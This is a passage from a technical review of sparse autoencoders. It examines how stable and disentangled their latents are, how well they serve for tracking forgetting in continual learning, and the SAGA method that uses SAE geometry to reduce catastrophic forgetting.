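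Klotz and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs in their vision benchmark, which doesn't measure absorption directly. On everyday scenes, the Matryoshka scores for response to edited images kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the TopK and BatchTopK scores had begun to decline by that size. But the Matryoshka scores were lower overall, so the results don't show that a Matryoshka SAE would give better latents for tracking.

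It is also unclear how common absorption is outside the cases where researchers first found it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data* reports no sign of it in SAEs trained on the feedforward layers of a language model, but cautions that the available test was not designed for these layers.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Two SAEs for a small language model shared 42% of their latents although they differed only in their random seed. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE, the share was 30%. When *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data* compared nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them.

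Many of these unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore probably misses some patterns that another training run would find.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that this instability is largely avoidable. They pair the latents of two SAEs one to one and average the cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions, ignoring the sign. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents averaged 0.80 on activations from Pythia-160M.

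That figure is consistent with the 42%, because it is an average similarity, while the 42% is the share of latents that matched. For example, the average would be 0.80 if three quarters of the latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents as the earlier study and chose each SAE type's settings to maximise agreement between runs.

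Similarity also increased with how often a latent fired, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. This may help Filus and colleagues, because their activity rule keeps only frequent latents. The 33 latents in the top group fired on at least 2.7% of words or word fragments, so a latent that passed a 5% rule would fall in that group. But words and images are only loosely comparable, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data* found that some unshared latents also fire often.

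Song and colleagues base their optimism partly on a uniqueness theorem. The theorem requires the dictionary to satisfy the spark condition, meaning that no two different codes with at most k active latents produce the same activation. The earlier dictionary of stripes (1, 0), fur (0, 1) and wheels (0.7, 0.7) satisfies this for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because stripes and fur together can produce the same activation as wheels.

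Two such dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly must be the same, up to the order and scale of their latents, if the data contain a suitable set of k × C(m, k)² codes. Here m is the number of latents and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them.

For the smallest synthetic test that Song and colleagues ran (k = 3, m = 16), this formula gives 940,800 codes. They used 50,000 samples, and the TopK SAE still matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97. The theorem's data requirement is therefore much stricter than necessary in that case.

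For Filus and colleagues' K of 10 and dictionary of 1,024 latents, the formula gives about 10⁴⁸ codes, but the first CIFAR-10 task has 25,000 training images. Their SAEs also don't reconstruct the activations exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining the SAEs would produce the same latents, although the latents might still be fairly consistent.

In another synthetic test, the SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features. Its latents matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95, but latents from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents could fit the same feature, and different runs selected different ones. Disagreement between SAEs therefore doesn't always mean that either is wrong.

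SAEs trained on vision models can also be unstable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2, changing only the random seed. After matching, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half the concepts remain and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60°, so it doesn't show how many latents would still respond to the same images.

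Fel and colleagues' solution is to require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. They report that this makes SAEs about as stable as older dictionary methods. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from these averages, also matches the reconstruction quality of standard SAEs.

However, stable latents aren't necessarily disentangled. An SAE with the same frozen random decoder in every run would be perfectly stable by this measure. Averaging real activations can also prevent latents from separating concepts. If every image with wheels also shows asphalt, any average that contains wheels also contains asphalt, so only the relaxed version could move towards wheels alone.

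Fel and colleagues tested whether SAEs could separate objects in artificial image collages, and found that relaxed archetypal SAEs gave more structured representations. Klotz and colleagues note that these collages lack the visual richness of real scenes.

### Patterns that need more than one direction

Some patterns can't have a disentangled latent because they don't correspond to a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Leask and colleagues, found that a group of GPT-2 latents represents the names of the weekdays as a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, so an SAE has to cover it with several latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data* suggests that SAEs trained with different seeds may divide such features differently, which would add to their instability.

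Curves are a similar case in vision. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies SAE latents in the second layer of a vision transformer that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. Several latents therefore share one continuous property, though the study doesn't test whether the network encodes the angle as a circle.

Suppose a layer encodes the angle θ of a curve as (cos θ, sin θ), and an SAE has eight latents at 45° intervals, each of which fires on curves within 22.5° of its own angle. If training on the second task rotates the circle by 45°, each latent fires on the images that used to activate its neighbour. If all angles are equally common, every latent is as active as before, so the deletion ratio is 0% even though all eight latents now respond to different images.

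If the second task instead removes the second coordinate, the layer produces (cos θ, 0). Only the latents at 0° and 180° can still fire strongly enough, so six of the eight count as deleted and the deletion ratio is 75%. A linear map can't restore those six, because the first coordinate doesn't show whether a curve points up or down. The ratio treats them as six lost concepts, although the network has lost half of one two-dimensional feature.

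### What Filus and colleagues' robustness checks cover

The robustness checks described earlier used two-task Tiny ImageNet with LwF and covered ten runs, six activity thresholds, five SAE batch sizes and four values of K, from 10 to 64. Only one test, of whether the active latents preserve class information, covered the other strategies and CIFAR-10.

The checks on K are somewhat relevant to disentanglement because a larger K puts less pressure on an SAE to combine patterns. It also lets more latents pass the activity rule. With 1,024 latents, the average latent fires on about 6% of images at K = 64, compared with 1% at K = 10. The main results stayed similar, which is mild evidence that they don't depend on a particular level of sparsity.

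The threshold checks are also relevant because a lower threshold includes the smaller pieces of split patterns. In the example where eight latents share the vanished pattern, lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.6% would change the deletion ratio from 0% to 8/14, or 57%. Filus and colleagues saw no comparable shift. But LwF causes few losses, so this configuration has few that splitting could cause to be counted more than once.

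The most important omission is that Filus and colleagues did not vary the dictionary size, which strongly affects splitting. They kept the expansion rate at 2 throughout. A direct test would be to train SAEs with expansion rates of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the same activations, ideally from a network trained with SGD, then compare the ordinary and activation-weighted deletion ratios.

Filus and colleagues don't say what changed between the ten runs. They report an average time of about 204 seconds, measured on the GPU that trained and evaluated the SAEs, while the classifiers trained on other GPUs. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that each run retrained the SAE on activations from the same classifier. If so, the runs show how the averages vary between SAEs, but not between separately trained classifiers.

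In either case, stable averages don't imply stable latents. If two SAEs each lose 30 of their 100 active latents, both have a deletion ratio of 30%, but they may share only half of their latents, and the ones they lose may represent different patterns. The results can still agree because both SAEs sample from the same activations, as two opinion polls can agree without interviewing the same people. Checking individual latents would require matching them across runs, which Filus and colleagues don't report doing.

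Their SAEs may also be less reproducible than those in larger studies. The first task of two-task Tiny ImageNet has about 10,000 training images, while Fel and colleagues used over 250 million image tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 language studies, examines data coverage as one factor affecting whether SAEs recover features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data* found that longer training increased agreement between seeds.

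### Which comparisons are reliable

Comparisons within one frozen SAE are the most reliable. Filus and colleagues found that deletion increased as more tasks followed and fell after translation. Both findings come from comparing the same latents under different conditions, so differences between dictionaries cannot have produced them. The size of the change is less certain, because a pattern represented by four latents is counted four times.

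Averages over many latents are also fairly reliable if researchers repeat them with several SAEs of the same size. The ten runs support this for LwF, but they don't show how much the averages would vary for SGD, EWC or DER++.

Counts from different dictionaries are harder to compare. Filus and colleagues found substantially more active latents on two-task Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to Tiny ImageNet's greater complexity, but more splitting could also raise the count. Järve and colleagues found that class-specific latents become more common during training, but this finding has a similar weakness because they trained a new SAE for each epoch they sampled.

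Each training strategy produces its own network and therefore its own SAE, so comparisons between strategies also involve different dictionaries. The SAEs have the same size and settings, so there is no obvious reason for one strategy to cause more splitting than another. But differences between the networks could affect how their SAEs divide the patterns. Retraining the SAEs several times for each strategy would show whether the differences in deletion between strategies exceed the variation from retraining.

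Claims about one named latent are the least reliable. Latent 370, whose top images show penguins, stayed active under DER++, but another SAE trained on the same activations might have two penguin latents or none. Researchers could strengthen such a claim by training several SAEs with different seeds and sizes at the first stage. If most of these SAEs had a penguin latent, and those latents all stayed active on the same images, that would be evidence about how the network encodes penguins rather than just about one SAE.

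## Whether the tracked latents matter to the model's output

A latent can respond to one coherent pattern and keep the same meaning across stages without affecting the network's classifications. Losing such a latent would not reduce accuracy, so the loss could not explain forgetting. The last premise of the argument for tracking latents is therefore that the network uses the patterns they represent.

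Most of the evidence so far is correlational. If a latent fires on birds and the network labels the same images as birds, both may depend on what the images show. Ablation is a more direct test, in which researchers set the latent to zero, decode the altered code and check whether the network's output changes. They can also test protection by training the network on a new task while penalising changes to the latent, then checking whether the network forgets less. Protection tests the effect on forgetting, but the result is harder to interpret because a penalty on one latent also limits changes to everything else that shares its direction.

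### Removing the inactive latents

Filus and colleagues used ablation to check their activity rule. They zeroed the latents that failed the rule and measured how well linear probes could still predict an image's class. If z is the original code, z′ is the code after zeroing and D is the decoder matrix, the altered activation is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

Applying only the decoded difference to h preserves what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing h with the decoded z′ would have removed that too, and this loss alone could have lowered accuracy.

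At the 5% threshold, the probes kept most of their accuracy under all four training strategies on both two-task sequences. For LwF on two-task Tiny ImageNet, accuracy dropped only slightly even at a 20% threshold. If about ten latents fire per image, at most 50 can pass that threshold, so the probes worked without most of the dictionary.

Accuracy fell slightly more at thresholds below 5%. Filus and colleagues suggest that permissive thresholds include less relevant latents, but this doesn't explain why zeroing fewer latents would reduce accuracy more. Differences this small may just be noise.

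The ablation shows that the inactive latents together carry little class information that the rest of the activation lacks. It is weaker evidence that the active latents carry the class information, because the reconstruction error also stays in the activation. Suppose an image produces the activation (3, 1.2), and the SAE reconstructs it as (2.8, 0.5) using an active latent with direction (1, 0) and an inactive one with direction (0, 1). Zeroing the inactive latent subtracts 0.5 and leaves (3, 0.7). A probe that checks whether the second value exceeds 0.6 gives the same answer as before, although the remaining 0.7 comes from the reconstruction error and not from any latent.

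The unexplained part of the activations could be large, since R² may be as low as 0.6. Probes that read latents instead of activations are less affected, because they can't use information that no latent captures. A useful additional test would be to zero the active latents and keep the inactive ones. If accuracy then collapsed, that would indicate that the probes depend on the active latents.

Average accuracy can also hide the importance of a rare latent. If a latent fires on 1% of images and the network misclassifies all of them without it, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

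### From the active set to single latents

Passing the test shows that the active set matters as a whole, but not that each latent in it does. If five of 100 active latents hold all the class information, the set passes even though the other 95 contribute nothing. The deletion ratio still counts all 100 equally.

Testing single latents would be cheap if the SAE reads the layer just before a linear classifier. Let wᶜ be the classifier's weights for class c, zₖ the latent's activation and dₖ its decoder direction. Zeroing latent k changes the score for class c by

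−zₖ(wᶜ · dₖ).

Suppose a latent has an activation of 2, and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.9 with the penguin class weights and 0.1 with the bison class weights. Removing the latent reduces penguin's lead over bison by 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6. If that lead was 1, the prediction changes to bison. A latent that raises every class score equally has no effect on the prediction, however large its activation.

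Single-latent ablation can also underestimate the importance of a latent that has a backup. If the predicted class leads by 2 and two latents each contribute 1.6 to its score, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both reverses it. Researchers would therefore have to test groups of related latents as well, and their results would depend on the accuracy of the decoder directions.

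These ablations tested the network right after the first task, before it had forgotten anything. To link a deleted latent to forgetting, researchers could add its old contribution zₖdₖ back to the later activation and check whether the network's own classifier recovers accuracy on the old task. Masip and colleagues also intervened when they rebuilt the classifier from the current feature vectors, but this changed only the classifier and left the features as they were.

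### What causes a vision latent to fire

Other causal tests cover the step from image to latent. In a vision transformer, the patches where a latent is most active may not contain the pattern it responds to, because each layer mixes information between patches. The common practice of interpreting a latent from its most active patches can therefore mislead researchers. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained a Matryoshka SAE on each layer of a CLIP vision transformer and found latents that were most active far from the image content that triggered them.

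Han and colleagues trace a latent's activation backwards through the SAE encoder and the transformer to score how much each patch of the input image contributed. For one latent, which they labelled "Despair", the most active patch was on the background floor, but the scores pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the latent fires only when such pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might have thought the latent detected floors.

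To check the scores, they inserted patches from the original into a blank image in order of importance and measured how quickly the latent's activation returned. Patches with high contribution scores restored it much better than patches where the latent itself was most active. Using contribution scores gave a modest gain even for latents that fire in the right place. But a few patches on a blank background don't look like a normal photograph, so the test shows what can trigger a latent more clearly than what usually does.

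Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Mismatches between where a latent activated and what caused it to activate were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14 of the 100. Many of the mismatched latents represented abstract or composite patterns, such as "knight in armour" or "three". Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective, but the trend fits how information spreads between patches as depth increases.

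This complicates some of the findings on forgetting. Masip and colleagues used activation maps to identify background latents such as asphalt. By the last block, an asphalt patch may also hold information about the truck standing on it, so the truck may have caused some of the activations. If so, the fading of an "asphalt" latent would mean something different. The same caution applies to PatchSAE, which also locates latents by their active patches.

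Whole images are the only evidence of what activates the ResNet latents that Filus and colleagues track. The top images for latent 687 include green plants and water as well as bison on grass, so they can't establish which of these is needed to activate it. Inserting or removing parts of the images could establish this, but not whether the latent affects the model's classification.

### Protecting an SAE's directions during training

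Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, turned SAEs from a diagnostic tool into a way to reduce forgetting. Their method is called Sparse Autoencoder Geometric Anchoring (SAGA). At the end of each task, it works as follows:

1. Take a snapshot of the replay buffer, which holds images from all tasks so far, and record the network's activation h for each image.
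2. Train a new TopK SAE on these activations.
3. For each image, compute the encoder's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in every latent for a small change in the activation.
4. Keep the r directions in activation space to which the latents are most sensitive, then discard the SAE.

For a TopK encoder, the Jacobian is simple. Its rows are the encoder weights of the latents that are on for that image, since a small change doesn't affect the others. A singular value decomposition then gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … and their sensitivities σ₁, σ₂, …, in decreasing order. While the network learns later tasks, SAGA adds the penalty

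(1/r) Σᵢ σᵢ²(vᵢ · δ)²,

where δ is the drift, meaning the image's current activation minus the stored one, and the sum runs over the r directions kept.

Suppose an asphalt latent and a wheels latent are active, with encoder weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The leading direction is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two weight vectors, with σ² = 1.6. The other direction is (−0.45, 0.89), with σ² = 0.4. If SAGA keeps only the leading direction, it protects a mixture of the two latents and does not penalize a drift of (−0.45, 0.89), even though that drift lowers the asphalt latent by 0.45 and raises the wheels latent by the same amount.

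Faber and colleagues compared SAGA with direct matching, which keeps the SAE and penalises the squared change in its latents. In the main runs, 16 latents were active per image and SAGA kept 16 directions. As long as the same latents stay active, SAGA's penalty is exactly 1/16 of the direct-matching penalty. The two penalties were therefore not equally strong at a given setting, which limits what the comparison can show about the choice of directions.

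Direct matching and SAGA also differ when a latent switches off. Suppose the code keeps only the larger of two values, and the activation drifts from (1.1, 1) to (1, 1.1). Direct matching treats this as one latent falling from 1.1 to 0 and another rising from 0 to 1.1, for a penalty of 2.42. SAGA measures a drift of −0.1 along the first latent's direction, for a penalty of 0.01, so it does little to prevent the kind of switching that a deletion ratio counts.

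### Accuracy and memory

The main experiments used a large vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and three datasets, each split into ten tasks. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The baselines were experience replay (ER), which mixes stored images into training; ER-ACE, a variant of ER with a modified loss; and DER++. The table gives class-incremental accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

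| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 76.01 | 73.68 | 61.58 |
| Direct matching of latents | 78.48 | 72.78 | 58.96 |
| SAGA, latest snapshot only | 72.31 | 66.85 | 53.67 |
| DER++ | 57.18 | 68.89 | 58.36 |
| ER-ACE | 63.86 | 56.93 | 57.09 |
| ER | 45.61 | 64.22 | 52.85 |

Direct matching did better on CIFAR-100, and SAGA did better on ImageNet-R. On CUB-200, the difference was about the size of the variation between runs, and direct matching had slightly less forgetting.

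SAGA beat the best replay baseline by 12.15, 4.79 and 3.22 points, but it also stored more. Every method had a live buffer of 500 images, and SAGA also kept a snapshot from each completed task. By the tenth task, it had nine snapshots with up to 4,500 entries in total, though many images would appear in several of them. With only the latest snapshot, SAGA fell below DER++ on CUB-200 and ImageNet-R. Its lead on those two datasets therefore depends on the older snapshots, but most of its lead on CIFAR-100 remains without them.

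SAGA's lead on CIFAR-100 also depends on the type of test. Under task-incremental evaluation, SAGA scored 97.5% and plain replay scored 95.2%, so most of SAGA's advantage on this dataset comes from telling apart classes from different tasks.

For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, SAGA reached 28.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 36.3% for DER++. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGA reached 28.3% and ER-ACE reached 32.4%, although SAGA forgot the least. SAGA beat direct matching by 7.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 points on Tiny ImageNet. Faber and colleagues point out that the pretrained and from-scratch experiments also differ in architecture and data, so pretraining may not explain the difference in their results.

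Similar methods exist for language models. In *SAE-FD*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise changes in the overall direction of an SAE's code and in the strength of latents that were active. They report 52.7% average accuracy with almost no forgetting on TRACE, a sequence of eight language tasks. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead let each latent drift by a limited amount. On one model, this gave an overall TRACE score of 0.559, compared with 0.565 for SAE-FD and 0.379 without protection.

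### Concept proxies or useful geometry?

If SAGA works because its SAEs find patterns that the network uses, then protecting other directions should work less well. Faber and colleagues tested random directions, the directions along which the stored activations vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA) and the directions that the old classifier weights most heavily. Each version kept the same number of directions, used the same snapshots and had the same total penalty weight. The transformer's class-incremental accuracies, in percent, were:

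| Protected directions | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the SAE | 76.08 | 72.55 | 61.44 |
| Random | 71.69 | 70.68 | 61.11 |
| PCA | 74.98 | 71.64 | 61.37 |
| Old classifier | 77.34 | 67.27 | 56.69 |

Penalizing drift along random directions beats the best replay baseline on all three datasets. It achieves about half of the SAE version's lead over that baseline on CUB-200, almost two thirds on CIFAR-100 and nine tenths on ImageNet-R. Because this penalty in effect mildly discourages drift in general, much of SAGA's benefit seems to come from keeping old activations roughly in place.

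The SAE directions still added 4.4 percentage points of accuracy over random ones on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on CUB-200. However, the SAE selects different directions for each image, while the other versions each use one set for a whole snapshot, and this difference could account for the extra accuracy. An untrained SAE would be a good control because it also selects directions image by image.

The old classifier's directions determine the old class scores, but protecting them worked best only on CIFAR-100 and worst on the other two datasets. The classifier keeps changing as new classes arrive, so the final classifier may need different directions. Accuracy after protection is therefore an imperfect measure of what the network used before.

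Faber and colleagues derive a more direct measure. For a linear classifier, their bound on how far the old class scores can move is

α√P + β‖δ‖,

where P is the penalty without the factor 1/r, α depends on how strongly the classifier reads the protected directions, and β on how strongly it reads all others. In the example with one protected direction, a classifier that subtracts asphalt from wheels reads only the unprotected direction. Its scores can change while the penalty stays at zero, so β carries the whole risk. Faber and colleagues don't estimate β in their experiments, but a small value would be good evidence that an SAE's directions cover what the classifier uses.

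The SAEs also differ from those researchers use to find concepts. They had 256 latents for activations with 512 or 768 dimensions, so they could not give separate latents to more features than the layer has neurons. For most datasets, each SAE trained on at most 500 images for 160 steps. When Faber and colleagues varied the dictionary from 256 to 4,096 latents on a ResNet-18, accuracy showed no clear trend, with 28.5% for the smallest dictionary and 28.1% for the largest. Dictionary size strongly affects which patterns get their own latent, so this result is easier to explain if the method does not depend on those patterns.

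Experiments with fewer directions support the same reading. With 64 latents active per image, keeping all 64 directions gave 79.5% on CIFAR-100, and keeping only four gave 75.6%. Four directions can limit the largest shared movements of the latents, though they can't hold all 64 in place.

Faber and colleagues don't claim that their directions correspond to individual concepts, and their results support only the weaker conclusion that an SAE can supply useful geometry. Direct matching comes closer to testing whether latents can serve as concept proxies, because it penalises changes in the latents themselves. However, it lacks a control that matches an equal number of arbitrary features instead.

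Researchers could run a stronger test by training two copies of a network, one with a penalty on changes to its penguin latent and the other with an equally strong penalty on changes to an unrelated latent that fires equally often. If the first copy remained better than the second at recognising penguins, but not other animals, that would be evidence that the penguin latent represents a pattern the network relies on.
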